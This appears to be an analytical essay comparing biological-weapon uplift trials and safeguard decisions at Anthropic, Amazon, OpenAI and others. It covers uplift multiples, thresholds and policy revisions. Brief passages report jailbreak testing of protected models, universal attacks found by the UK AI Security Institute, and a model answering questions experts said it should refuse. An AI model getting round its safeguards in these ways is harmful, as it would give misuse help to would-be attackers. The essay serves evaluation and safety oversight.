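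Stein-Perlman observed that, by August 2025, Anthropic and three competitors were saying their most powerful models might have dangerous biological capabilities. Once a company says that, its claim to be safe depends on safeguards that stop extremists from misusing the model through its services and from getting a copy.

For that reason, it was awkward that Anthropic had removed sophisticated insiders from the threats its ASL-3 security standard covers only eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4. Anthropic called this a "minor revision". It may have been, but relaxing a requirement just before applying it invites the suspicion that the company could not have met the original. Outsiders can't settle the question without knowing how many employees the exclusion covers and what protections were already in place.

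The change is easier to defend if the only concern is a novice making a biological weapon, because a novice is unlikely to have an accomplice inside Anthropic. But if an employee stole the model and sold or leaked it, novices could eventually use a copy without classifiers.

Obsolete's complaint was about Anthropic's September 2023 commitment to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 without having specified the ASL-4 safeguards. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. The company later added that its current policy did define the capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete answered that the original commitment had also included tests to warn when a model was approaching those thresholds.

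Anthropic could rule out the need for ASL-4 without specifying that level's safeguards, because it only had to compare the model with the capability threshold. But the promise to specify them would have made the company plan those safeguards before it was under pressure to release a model that needed them. In February 2026, Anthropic still described its higher safety levels as "largely undefined".

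The spokesperson rejected the idea that Anthropic could change its policy at will. Changes need approval from the board, which must consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that Anthropic created to hold itself accountable. This is a check on executives, but an internal one. Perrigo noted in 2025 that the company judged its own compliance and faced no outside penalty for breaking the policy, apart from damage to its reputation. Since then, according to Anthropic's February 2026 announcement, California, New York and the European Union have begun to require developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks, though publishing a framework does not by itself let outsiders verify an uplift trial.

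### Suspicions of marketing

Some commentators doubted the warnings. The Stack's *Claude 4 of blackmail bioweapons and bad code* suggested that a close reading showed the risks to be low, and that a cynic might wonder about the "potential marketing utility of such warnings". In support, it quoted Anthropic's view that the Claude 4 models were still far from speeding up computational biology. But Anthropic used its computational biology tests to check whether the models could help expert weapons programmes, so those tests are a poor guide to whether a novice could write a better acquisition plan, which was the concern behind ASL-3.

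Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, thinks Anthropic has always paid too much attention to possible catastrophes and too little to the harm that current systems cause, including everyday chatbot errors, according to the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*. She said the company had used a "veneer of safety" to market itself. She was responding to a later change in Anthropic's safety policy, not the 2025 trials, but her criticism covered the company's approach from its first policy onwards.

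AI Now Institute's *Anthropic has a plan to keep its AI from building a nuclear weapon* reports that she has also described Anthropic's safeguards against nuclear weapons as "security theater". She argues that a classifier has nothing to protect if Claude never learned any nuclear secrets. This argument is less persuasive for biology, where much of the relevant knowledge is public. The acquisition trial also measured how much Claude added to what people could find for themselves, so its result did not depend on the model knowing secrets.

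A warning that a product might help terrorists advertises how capable it is, and Anthropic benefits from a reputation for caution. But the stronger safeguards also gave some customers a reason to try a competitor, which Anthropic would have avoided if it only wanted publicity. Anthropic also declined to say that Claude Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, though saying so would have made the announcement more dramatic.

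The laboratory trial is further evidence against the idea that the industry only wanted alarming results. An industry body helped pay for a study that could have undercut its members' warnings, and the researchers published a null result. The evidence is limited because the funders committed their money before they knew the outcome. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 27% of people with AI and 12% of people without it would complete the core sequence, so the funders may well have expected the trial to confirm their concerns.

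Khlaaf's complaint about priorities would still apply even if every uplift multiple were accurate. A trial can help show whether Claude makes a rare catastrophe more likely, but it can't show how a company should divide its safety work between that danger and the fraud and malware that people already use its models for.

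## What did Anthropic test after Claude Opus 4?

After May 2025, Anthropic's published trials moved from novices to trained biologists. By November, its list of tests no longer included the acquisition trial. Instead, people with PhD-level training tried to work out how to rebuild a difficult virus. Anthropic was already applying ASL-3 safeguards to its top models and now needed to know whether they were still enough. People using Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high as the control group, just under a limit of 2, and Anthropic kept the model at ASL-3.

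### The releases before November

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025 without any new trial involving people. Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025) explains that company policy required a full assessment only when a model was "notably more capable" than the last model fully assessed. A model met that standard if its improvement on automated tests was equivalent to at least a fourfold increase in effective compute (a measure of the resources and methods behind a model), or if six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. Claude Opus 4.1 met neither condition. Anthropic still ran automated tests to track progress, but left out uplift trials and expert red-teaming because they take so many resources.

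Claude Opus 4.1's automated scores were close to Claude Opus 4's. It scored 0.86 on the first long virology task, compared with 0.84 for Claude Opus 4, and 0.67 on the second, compared with 0.72. Anthropic also kept the ASL-3 safeguards in place as a precaution, so a new acquisition trial could have changed them only by giving the company grounds to remove them.

The trial Anthropic skipped might still have narrowed the wide margin of error around Claude Opus 4's multiple. Claude Opus 4.1 was so similar to its predecessor that testing it would have nearly repeated the May experiment. Repeating a test can also expose mistakes. In the same addendum, Anthropic corrected two of the five scores it had published in May for a test of evading DNA-synthesis screening.

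Anthropic then released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September under ASL-3 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 in October under ASL-2. Anthropic said it used ASL-2 for Haiku 4.5 because its tests had found only limited CBRN risk, according to CMSWire's *Anthropic introduces Claude Haiku 4.5*. Neither model appears in the comparison of virology trial results that Anthropic published in November.

The automated results alone made ASL-2 hard to defend for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.89 and 0.88 on the long virology tasks, according to the system card for Claude Opus 4.5. Both scores are above the 0.80 threshold for ruling a model in, which Claude Sonnet 4 had missed on both tasks. In May, Anthropic had needed the acquisition trial to help decide about a model of this class, but four months later such a trial would have made little difference for the Sonnet line.

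For Claude Opus 4.5, released in November, Anthropic again listed only tests of the model by itself for the ASL-3 threshold, with no human trial. The model scored 0.845 and 0.912 on the two tasks. Anthropic says both scores are higher than Claude Sonnet 4.5's, but the first is lower. Anthropic doesn't explain why it stopped reporting the acquisition trial. The most likely reason is that it no longer expected to clear a top model for ASL-2, however novices performed with the model's help.

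### The virology trial for Claude Opus 4.5

The trial Anthropic did report in November was its "ASL-4 virology uplift trial". Participants had to determine the step-by-step protocol for reconstructing a challenging virus. Anthropic chose the task to represent the highly specialised knowledge needed to work with catastrophic agents. Deloitte designed the trial and its rubric, which included 18 possible critical failures.

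The assisted participants used a helpful-only version of Claude Opus 4.5 from earlier in its training, and the control group had only the internet. In a system card published the following April, Anthropic said that the groups had 10 and 11 people and that everyone had 16 hours to work, which the Claude Opus 4.5 groups could spread over four days.

| Model | Average score with Claude | Uplift multiple | Average critical failures, out of 18 |
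|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40.3% | 1.32 | 9.57 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 49.8% | 1.82 | 8.36 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 66.8% | 1.97 | 5.8 |

Before the trial, Anthropic had registered that it would treat either of two results as an important sign of growing capability. These were an uplift multiple above 2 and an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures, a quarter of the possible total, among people using the model.

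Claude Opus 4.5 fell about one percentage point short of the first threshold. The control group averaged about 33.9%, so the assisted group needed just over double that, 67.8%, and averaged 66.8%. With ten people in the group, one person scoring about 11 points higher would have put the model over the threshold. The model missed the other threshold by a wider margin, as participants averaged 1.3 more critical failures than it allowed.

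Anthropic called both limits "highly conservative" and said it might revise them. A single critical failure would probably ruin a protocol, so a group averaging four critical failures would still be far from success.

A limit on failures avoids the multiple's ceiling, since the assisted group can meet it however well the control group does. But the assisted group's failure count alone doesn't measure uplift, because unusually good virologists might meet the limit without Claude's help. The two limits are more informative together than separately, and would be more informative still if Anthropic had discussed the control group's failures in its text.

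The models' results are less comparable than they appear in the table, because the Claude Opus 4 groups had only two days. Anthropic accounts for this in the multiples by comparing each assisted group with its own control group, but the raw scores and failure counts are not adjusted. Some of the drop from 8.36 failures to 5.8 may have come from having more days to check the work. The difference in days matters less if the Claude Opus 4 groups also had the 16-hour limit, which equals two eight-hour days, but Anthropic doesn't say how many hours those groups worked.

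### Why the multiples can't be set beside those of May

The results for Claude Opus 4 in May (2.53) and Claude Opus 4.5 in November (1.97) came from experiments with different participants and different tasks, so the lower figure does not show that Claude had become less helpful.

| | Acquisition trial, May 2025 | Virology trial, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Novices | People with PhD-level training |
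| Task | An end-to-end plan for obtaining a biological weapon | A detailed protocol for rebuilding a difficult virus |
| Time | Up to two days | Four days for the Claude Opus 4.5 groups |
| Capability threshold in question | Significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds | Substantial help to moderately resourced state programmes |
| Limit for the multiple | 2.8 | 2 |
| Multiple for Claude Opus 4 | 2.53 | 1.82 |

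Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 in both kinds of trial, and its uplift multiple was much lower in the virology trial. The control groups scored about the same, with 25% in the acquisition trial and roughly 27% in the virology trial, so nearly all of the difference comes from the people who had Claude. They averaged 63% on acquisition plans and 50% on virology protocols.

These trials can't show whether Claude helps novices more than experts, because the task and the rubric changed along with the participants. The results may differ because Claude Opus 4 had less knowledge of the harder task. To separate these explanations, Anthropic would have to give novices and experts the same assignment.

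The virology task asks for far more technical detail than an end-to-end acquisition plan does, but it covers only one stretch of the work. It is also an odd match for the capability threshold it was meant to inform. Anthropic was worried that a model might lift a second-tier state weapons programme to the standard of a first-tier one. Such programmes have teams, laboratories and years to work, so a trial in which a biologist writes a protocol alone for 16 hours tests only a small part of how a model could help them. Anthropic concedes that it has a limited understanding of these programmes, partly because access to information is restricted, and that it doesn't know well how a model's abilities translate into risk.

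### How Claude Opus 4.5 stayed at ASL-3

In its conclusions, Anthropic singled out the trial as the most notable of its biological results. Claude Opus 4.5 had been "meaningfully more helpful to participants than previous models", but the protocols still contained critical errors that would have made them fail. Anthropic determined that the model had not crossed the ASL-4 threshold, but acknowledged that the case was "less clear" than it would have liked.

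The rest of the evidence was mixed. A bioengineering and biosecurity expert who questioned the model for two days found that, unlike earlier models, it produced some creative ideas for enhanced biological threats that seemed credible. Anthropic called this a preliminary early warning sign. On basic bioinformatics, the model scored 0.737 against 0.623 for human experts, who had attempted only some of the questions. On six computational biology tasks, it passed the lower limit on the same three that earlier models had passed. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tested the model, but Anthropic published no results.

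Elsewhere in the same system card, Anthropic writes that current models are "significantly far away" from the ASL-4 threshold. This is hard to reconcile with a judgement that was less clear than the company wanted. In the next system card, Anthropic changed the phrase to "short of" the threshold.

Anthropic cleared Claude Opus 4.5 even though its multiple was only 1.5% below its limit. In May, Anthropic had considered Claude Opus 4's multiple, about 10% below its limit, too close to clear the model. The critical errors can't fully explain the difference, because every plan in the May trial also contained at least one.

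A better reason is that the limit of 2 was meant to flag growing capability, while 2.8 had marked the edge of acceptable risk, so being near the first is less alarming. Another is that failing to clear the model would have had very different consequences. The ASL-3 safeguards were ready to use in May, but in November Anthropic had not yet worked out what most of ASL-4 would involve, so a finding that it couldn't rule out the higher threshold might have held up the release. Anthropic doesn't cite this as a reason, but it did respond to the uncertainty by prioritizing better threat models, tests and safeguards for that threshold.

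In *Claude Opus 4.5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepted that the model did not need ASL-4 but noted that the 1.97 figure "is not that much less than 2". He wanted Anthropic to be much more specific about what ASL-4 meant. He also objected to how the company treated its tests, arguing that when a model passes a limit meant to rule out danger, the developer needs a new test and its executives' judgement is a poor substitute. Mowshowitz quoted another commentator, Peter Wildeford, who thought Claude Opus 4.5 was safe enough but saw "a concerning shift from benchmarks to vibes".

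The uplift trial partly addresses that complaint because Anthropic fixed its numerical limits in advance, though this did not guarantee that the limits would hold.

### The trials of 2026

Anthropic repeated the virology trial for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and the model did slightly worse than its predecessor. Ten people using it averaged 52% and 6.6 critical failures. They had three days, one fewer than the Claude Opus 4.5 groups. In the same system card, Anthropic restated Claude Opus 4.5's results without explanation as 61% and 5.6 failures, down from the 66.8% and 5.8 it originally published. Harsher grading would explain the lower score but not the smaller number of failures. In November, Anthropic had said it was asking more virologists for feedback, so it may have had the protocols regraded. If the control score stayed the same, Claude Opus 4.5's multiple over the control group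 would fall from 1.97 to about 1.8, further below the threshold it had nearly reached.

Anthropic also stopped mentioning the multiple of 2 and lowered the limit that would count as a warning from 4.5 critical failures to 1.8, or 10% of the possible total. After consulting experts, it had decided that the new limit better represented the obstacles people meet when they turn a complex protocol into physical work. The change did not affect the result for Claude Opus 4.6, whose 6.6 critical failures were above both limits. Two months later, in April, Anthropic reported results for Claude Mythos Preview, a more powerful model that it had not put on general release. Twelve people using it averaged 4.3 critical failures, which would have met the original limit but not the new one.

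The new limit is easy to defend, since a protocol with four critical failures doesn't work and Anthropic had warned that it might revise the old limit. But the company had described the original limit as a sign of increasing capability, and Mythos Preview would have triggered it. The best protocol written with Mythos Preview still had two critical failures, the same number as the best from the Claude Opus 4.6 group.

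Anthropic also had Mythos Preview attempt the task five times by itself, with extra tools. Those protocols averaged 4.0 critical failures, so people may not have been adding much by then. Five attempts are too few to show that the model did better alone, but if it can do about as well without a human partner, developers could run this kind of test far more cheaply. Such tests would not show how people affect the results, such as by catching or missing errors.

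Anthropic also gave biologists other tasks. For Claude Opus 4.6, it gave 20 people with PhDs in molecular biology either a Claude model or only the internet, and up to 20 hours to write reports on novel biological workflows. Those with Claude scored about twice as high, but the graders did not broadly judge any plan to be highly creative or likely to succeed. For Mythos Preview, ten biologists spent up to 16 hours planning a catastrophic biological scenario, and graders found technical gaps in even the best submissions. They also noticed that the model sometimes elaborated on a participant's unworkable idea without challenging it. Anthropic had by then acknowledged that the margin for ruling out the higher threshold was "narrowing", mostly because its automated tests could no longer rule it out.

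### How Anthropic now treats the two thresholds

In February 2026, Anthropic adopted a policy that replaced its old CBRN thresholds with two for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers significant help with known weapons to people with basic technical backgrounds, and so replaces the threshold behind the 2025 acquisition trials. CB-2 covers novel weapons. Anthropic also reclassified its virology trial under the new policy. In November 2025, the trial was a test for the higher CBRN threshold, but by April 2026 Anthropic listed it under known weapons, on the grounds that the virus and the method for recovering it were already published.

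Anthropic has mostly stopped trying to establish whether a model has crossed the lower threshold. In the July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic said this was difficult to determine with full confidence, and that it conservatively treated the model as though it had. The real-time classifiers and other safeguards were already in place, so the exact answer mattered less. This is a sensible way to handle an uncertain risk, but it removes the main reason for running another novice trial, which was to decide whether a model needed those safeguards.

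In April, Anthropic's higher threshold referred to significant help for teams with expert backing. Anthropic admitted that, on a very literal reading, Mythos Preview and many other models already gave such help by making people more productive. By July, it had reworded the threshold to require that a model could substitute for the scarce specialists whose expertise is the main barrier to developing a novel weapon.

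Anthropic ran no trials with people for Claude Opus 5, because it judged the model no more capable in this area than the earlier Claude Mythos 5. The two models scored similarly on the automated tests, so Anthropic looked for other evidence and described a small experiment in which each model ran a 24-hour protein-design project by itself. Mythos 5 delivered all 30 requested designs. Claude Opus 5 tried twice, delivering 17 the first time and none the second. Three runs are weak evidence for ranking two models, but they showed a difference that did not appear in the automated tests. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 with the same level of ASL-3 protections as Claude Opus 4.8.

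## Did other developers run comparable trials?

Amazon and OpenAI both compared people who had their models with people who didn't, but neither experiment closely matches Anthropic's. Amazon ran a much larger planning trial and found no material uplift in biology. OpenAI gave novices one-hour quizzes and found that ChatGPT agent made little difference, but OpenAI left the model's safeguards on. Outside reviewers found no trial of this kind for the models that Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had released by mid-2025.

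In summer 2025, the Future of Life Institute looked for human uplift trials at seven companies, not including Amazon, and credited only Anthropic with one. It entered "None" for DeepSeek, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu AI. Meta and OpenAI had both run trials in 2024, so "None" can be correct for them only if it refers to newer models. *Google DeepMind Falls Behind OpenAI in Latest Safety Review* (Hardin, 2025) announced the comparison on July 17. OpenAI's entry became out of date that same day, when the company published its quiz results.

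### Amazon's test of Nova Premier

Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework sets a threshold much like Anthropic's. A model crosses it if it gives expert-level, interactive instruction that is materially better than public tools and enables a non-expert to reliably produce and deploy a CBRN weapon. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025) explains how Amazon checked its most capable model against that threshold. The paper says Amazon used "uplift studies", but the biological study it describes had no control group, and nobody in it tried to do a task with the model's help.

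Instead, three specialists graded the model's answers to 120 questions, scoring each answer from 0 to 10 for accuracy, completeness and safety. Nemesys Insights, an outside firm, chose the questions, half on synthetic biology and half on microbiology and delivery systems.

Nova Premier refused 17% of the 120 questions outright and partly deflected another 18%. It answered the remaining 78 directly, including 44 that the experts had said it should definitely not answer. Amazon reports this as a false-negative rate of 61%, which implies that the experts had put about 72 questions in that category. The direct answers averaged 8.7 for accuracy, 6.6 for completeness and 4.2 for safety, where a lower score is safer.

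Nemesys concluded that Nova Premier routinely showed an ability that was "necessary but not sufficient" to cross the threshold for biological weapons. That is a careful reading of the scores. A model must get the biology right to teach a novice much, but an accurate answer adds nothing if the novice could have found it with a search engine, which the study couldn't check.

The refusal figures are harder to reconcile with Amazon's stated judgment that Nova Premier was safe to release with its existing safeguards, which included refusal training and content filters. The model had answered most of the questions that experts thought it should never answer. Filters outside the model might have caught some of those answers, but Amazon does not say whether they were running during the test. Amazon's case therefore depended mainly on the model being unable to take a novice all the way to a weapon,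 which the 120 questions could not establish. The company promised more rigorous studies for later models.

### Amazon's planning trial

*Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli et al., 2026) reports that Nemesys ran a study with nearly 800 participants and judged the model to be below the overall CBRN threshold. But the study found that Nova 2.0 Lite meaningfully improved the scientific and technical parts of radiological attack plans. Amazon responded by strengthening its filters and its monitoring of the relevant topics.

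The report covers all this in one paragraph, with no scores and no mention of a control group. Amazon also treats the results for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons as confirmation that its safety systems worked, which follows only if those systems were on during the study. If they were, the results can't show whether the model was unable to help or merely refused.

In July 2026, Gupta and colleagues published a fuller account of what is probably the same study, a trial that Amazon and Nemesys ran on an unnamed pre-release model. The two papers share five authors, and in both the only material uplift was for radiological weapons. But Gupta and colleagues count 527 "usable" participants, so the other paper's larger figure may include people whose plans they had to leave out.

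Nemesys invited more than 7,000 people, and over 2,000 registered. Participants in the biological trial needed at least one college-level course in a subject such as microbiology or cell biology, but could not have finished a biology degree or have equivalent experience. Gupta and colleagues excluded people with no training because they thought such people could not act on a model's advice. Anthropic's concern extends to people with an undergraduate science degree, some of whom would have been too qualified for Amazon's trial.

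The 139 participants in biology worked in three groups:

- 45 people wrote a plan without the model on the first day and revised it with the model on the second.
- 45 people wrote a plan without the model and then stopped.
- 49 people wrote a plan with the model from the start.

Comparing the last group's plans with the 90 plans written without the model shows how much the model helps people start from nothing. The change in the first group's plans after revision shows how much it helps people improve plans they have already written.

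| | Anthropic, May 2025 | Amazon's biological trial |
|---|---|---|
| People writing with the model | 8 to 10 for each model | 49 |
| People writing without it | 8 to 10 | 90 |
| Time to write a plan | Up to two days | Six hours, plus four for revisions |
| What the plan covered | Obtaining a weapon | Obtaining a weapon and using it |
| Definition of a novice | Not published | Minimum and maximum levels of education |
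| Graders knew who had used the model | Not stated | No |
| Published comparison | Both groups' averages and the multiple | Differences between groups on each measure |

Amazon's trial had more participants, which makes its estimate of the difference between the groups much more precise. If individual scores in both trials had a standard deviation of 13 points on a 100-point scale, the margin of error on that difference would be about 12 points in Anthropic's trial and 4.5 in Amazon's.

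Amazon also took more care over grading. Participants knew the model only by an alias, which hid its developer. Staff checked each finished plan for phrases that would reveal a chatbot's involvement. At least two technical experts and two specialists in terrorism or security then scored it, and Nemesys brought in another grader when two experts disagreed widely. Twelve technical experts covered biology alone. Anthropic relied on one firm's graders and has not said how often they agreed.

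### Why Amazon found no material uplift in biology

Gupta and colleagues found less cause for concern about biological weapons than about the other three kinds. This does not contradict Anthropic's results, because the two companies tested different models under different conditions.

If the unnamed model was Nova 2.0 Lite, it was probably weaker at biology than Claude Opus 4. Krishna and colleagues report that Nova 2.0 Lite scored 29% on SecureBio's virology test, above the expert average but well below the best model's 43.8% as of June 2025. Participants also had six hours to write a first plan, compared with up to two days in Anthropic's trial, so they had less time to ask the follow-up questions that biosecurity specialists worry about most. If the model refused some requests, it would have looked less useful than a helpful-only version.

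Amazon's rule for declaring uplift is also demanding, because a model must help people both write a plan and revise one. This guards against false alarms, but an attacker needs only one kind of help. A model that was excellent at helping people write plans but useless for revising them would not be declared to provide uplift. This could realistically happen, because the two measurements moved significantly in opposite directions for at least one of the four weapon types.

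The graders' average estimates of how likely a plan was to end with the release of an agent were also below Amazon's threshold of 26%. For biological plans written or revised with the model, the technical experts' average was 7% and the security specialists' was 25%. Amazon used the lower figure, which is reasonable if the security specialists could not see the scientific mistakes. But this makes the result depend on the technical experts, since the security specialists' average was only one point below the threshold.

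Amazon based its thresholds on past plots, and set the limit at a 26% chance of success for biological plans but only 7% for radiological ones. Past plots are a strange reason to tolerate a higher chance of success for a weapon that could cause a pandemic, even if they may be a sensible guide to how often plots succeed.

Gupta and colleagues report that, in response to the radiological finding, Amazon added examples of the problem to the model's training and updated its content moderation, and that the model no longer exceeded the thresholds when the company retested it. Anthropic has published no similar before-and-after result from its acquisition trial, although its separate safeguards trial compared protected and unprotected models.

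Overall, Amazon disclosed more about its method and Anthropic more about its scores. Anthropic also published its results when it released the model, in time for readers to judge the release decision. Amazon's January report appeared after Nova 2.0 Lite was available, and the detailed design, which appeared six months later, did not name the model.

### OpenAI's decision on ChatGPT agent

In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse websites, run code and carry out tasks for a user. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) explains that OpenAI treated it as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry, the level at which the company's Preparedness Framework calls for extra safeguards. A model reaches that level if it could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could do this and called its decision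 precautionary.

This was close to the position Anthropic had taken two months earlier. Keren Gu, a safety researcher at OpenAI, gave Fortune (2025) a similar explanation of the decision, and an OpenAI colleague said that releasing the model without comprehensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible". The companies reached this position differently. Anthropic had a numerical limit for uplift and a model close to it, while OpenAI argued from the trend across its models. Its earlier models were already on the cusp of the "High" level, and it reasoned that several small improvements could together move a model into that level even if none looked important alone.

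The tests behind that judgement were mixed:

- On unpublished questions about practical laboratory know-how, ChatGPT agent and the earlier models all beat 63%, the score of a biologist at the 80th percentile. None reached the 80% that experts achieved by consensus.
- On finding errors in laboratory protocols, ChatGPT agent scored higher than any earlier OpenAI model but lower than the median expert.
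- On virology troubleshooting, it did no better than its predecessors, though all of them beat the average human score.
- SecureBio gave it ten very hard questions that required extensive searching of the literature. It answered four correctly, while OpenAI's earlier o3 model averaged 1.5.

OpenAI also considered the views of seven biosafety and biosecurity specialists, who each spent three to five hours with a helpful-only version of the model. They saw substantial potential for uplift, especially for graduate students and researchers who already had laboratory experience. They thought novices would still lack practical skills and judgement, and that some of the model's mistakes could set even a semi-experienced person back by months. These were experts' estimates of uplift for other people, and OpenAI did not report a trial that measured how much the helpful-only version improved a novice's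 work.

### What OpenAI's quizzes measured

OpenAI tested novices with the version of ChatGPT agent it planned to release. After a trial run with experienced testers who had no background in biosafety, it used contractors trained in science or engineering subjects other than biology. Everyone spent at least a day getting used to the agent, then took two one-hour quizzes, each with 10 to 15 long-answer questions about making a biological agent. Participants could use search engines but no language model for the first quiz, and ChatGPT agent for the second.

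| Quiz topic | Without ChatGPT agent | With ChatGPT agent | Uplift multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 44.7% ± 4.3% (38 people) | 50.5% ± 7.9% (48 people) | 1.13 |
| Second agent | 37.8% ± 7.4% (48 people) | 36.9% ± 9.7% (33 people) | 0.98 |

The group sizes suggest that about 86 people took part, each answering questions on one topic with the model and on the other without it. If so, the results for each topic compare people who had the model with different people who didn't, as in Anthropic's trial.

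Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI states that its ± figures are 95% confidence intervals. The calculation used earlier for the Claude 4 trial gives an interval of about 0.94 to 1.36 for the multiple on the first topic and 0.70 to 1.35 for the second. Both upper bounds are far below Claude Opus 4's multiple of 2.53.

OpenAI designed the study to detect a large effect, which it defined as 0.6 standard deviations. It tested whether ChatGPT agent's effect was larger than that and got p-values of 0.95 and 0.99. Testing whether the effect was smaller than 0.6 would therefore give p-values of roughly 0.05 and 0.01. This makes the quizzes evidence against a large benefit under these conditions, rather than just a failure to detect one, which could happen in any small study. A moderate benefit remains possible, particularly on the first topic.

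OpenAI's quizzes tested what a novice could get from ChatGPT agent with its safeguards in place, while Anthropic's acquisition trial used a model that did not refuse. Anthropic's safeguards trial is a closer counterpart, in which eight people used a protected model with a jailbreak and another eight used an unprotected one. OpenAI's study was several times larger but had no unprotected group, so it can't show whether the safeguards removed a large uplift or there was little to remove.

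A quiz also doesn't test most of what makes a long conversation with a model useful. OpenAI expects a serious attacker to use a model repeatedly over weeks or months, but its participants had an hour. They answered questions chosen by someone else, while a person writing an acquisition plan must first work out what to ask. OpenAI acknowledges that the quiz was an imperfect proxy and describes it as "some additional reassurance".

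Elsewhere in the system card, the company relies on it more heavily, citing the novices' lack of significant uplift to conclude that there is a low risk of users assembling dangerous information from many harmless-looking questions. One-hour quizzes are weak evidence about people who spread their questions over many sessions.

The main evidence that OpenAI's safeguards worked came from people trying to break them. OpenAI had trained the model to refuse help with weapons and to give only general answers to other risky biology questions. A fast classifier picked out conversations about biology, and a slower reasoning model then decided whether each answer was safe to show. On deliberately difficult examples, the reasoning model caught about 84% of the dangerous content. The UK AI Security Institute found seven universal attacks that worked on early versions. OpenAI fixed them and set up a bug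 bounty for new attacks, as Anthropic did.

OpenAI also treated its next major model, gpt-5-thinking (the reasoning version of GPT-5), as "High" capability in biology and chemistry, again without definitive evidence that it had reached that level.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

There is less evidence about the other large developers. In June 2025, Ho and Berg compared developers' biological tests and counted ten for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and four for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. They judged the tests of Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Meta's Llama 4 to be even less comprehensive. About 80% of Google DeepMind's tests were question-and-answer benchmarks, compared with about 40% of Anthropic's. Benchmarks are easy to repeat and compare, but they can't measure how much a model adds to what a person could do alone.

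Meta is the more surprising case, because it had run a planning trial for Llama 3 only a year earlier. It arguably had a stronger reason than Anthropic to repeat the trial, since people who download a model's weights can remove any classifier the company adds. In December, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) urged Meta to be more cautious about releasing weights and to explain its testing methods more clearly.

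Meta's definition of uplift could also make a new trial hard to compare with Anthropic's. According to Gupta and colleagues, Meta measures uplift against a baseline of textbooks, the internet and existing AI. A control group with other companies' chatbots would probably score higher than one with only basic internet resources, so the same model would show less uplift.

Ho and Berg found no information from xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek about whether they had tested their models for biological risk. Their review came out before xAI released Grok 4. By December, xAI had published a safety framework, and the Future of Life Institute was asking it to share more detailed methods and to allow more pre-release testing than it had for Grok 4. The institute's reviewers gave xAI and Meta a D for risk assessment, Google DeepMind a C+, and Anthropic and OpenAI a B. Those grades cover much more than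 biology, and the institute stopped collecting evidence before Google DeepMind released Gemini 3 Pro.

A company may have run a trial that these reviews don't include. Gupta and colleagues' list of uplift studies from 2023 to 2026 has none by Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI, but it also omits Meta's Llama 3 trial and OpenAI's quizzes, both of which are public. A company could also have run a trial without publishing the results.

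These gaps make Anthropic's results harder to interpret. Ho and Berg considered o4-mini broadly as capable as Claude Opus 4, but nobody knows how people using it would have done in the acquisition trial. If they had done equally well, Anthropic's safeguards would have blocked only one of several sources of the same help. That would not have justified leaving Claude unprotected, but one company's uplift multiple is a poor measure of how much help was available to the public.

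The table lists the trials alongside the safeguard decisions. The entries for the last three companies reflect what outside reviewers had found by July 2025. Those reviews did not cover the companies' decisions about biological safeguards.

| Company and model | Human uplift trial | Control group | Result for biology | Safeguard decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | Yes, planning | Yes | Multiple of 2.53 | ASL-3 as a precaution |
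| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4 | Yes, planning | Yes | Multiple of 1.70 | ASL-2 |
| Amazon, Nova Premier | No, experts graded answers | No | Ability "necessary but not sufficient" to cross the threshold | Released with existing safeguards |
| Amazon, Nova 2.0 Lite | Yes, planning | Yes, if Gupta and colleagues describe the same study | Below the threshold | Extra safeguards for radiological topics only |
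| OpenAI, ChatGPT agent | Yes, quizzes with safeguards on | Yes | Multiples of 1.13 and 0.98 | "High" safeguards as a precaution |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | None found | None found | No uplift result found | Not covered |
| Meta, Llama 4 | None found | None found | No uplift result found | Not covered |
| xAI, models before Grok 4 | None found | None found | No biological tests found | Not covered |
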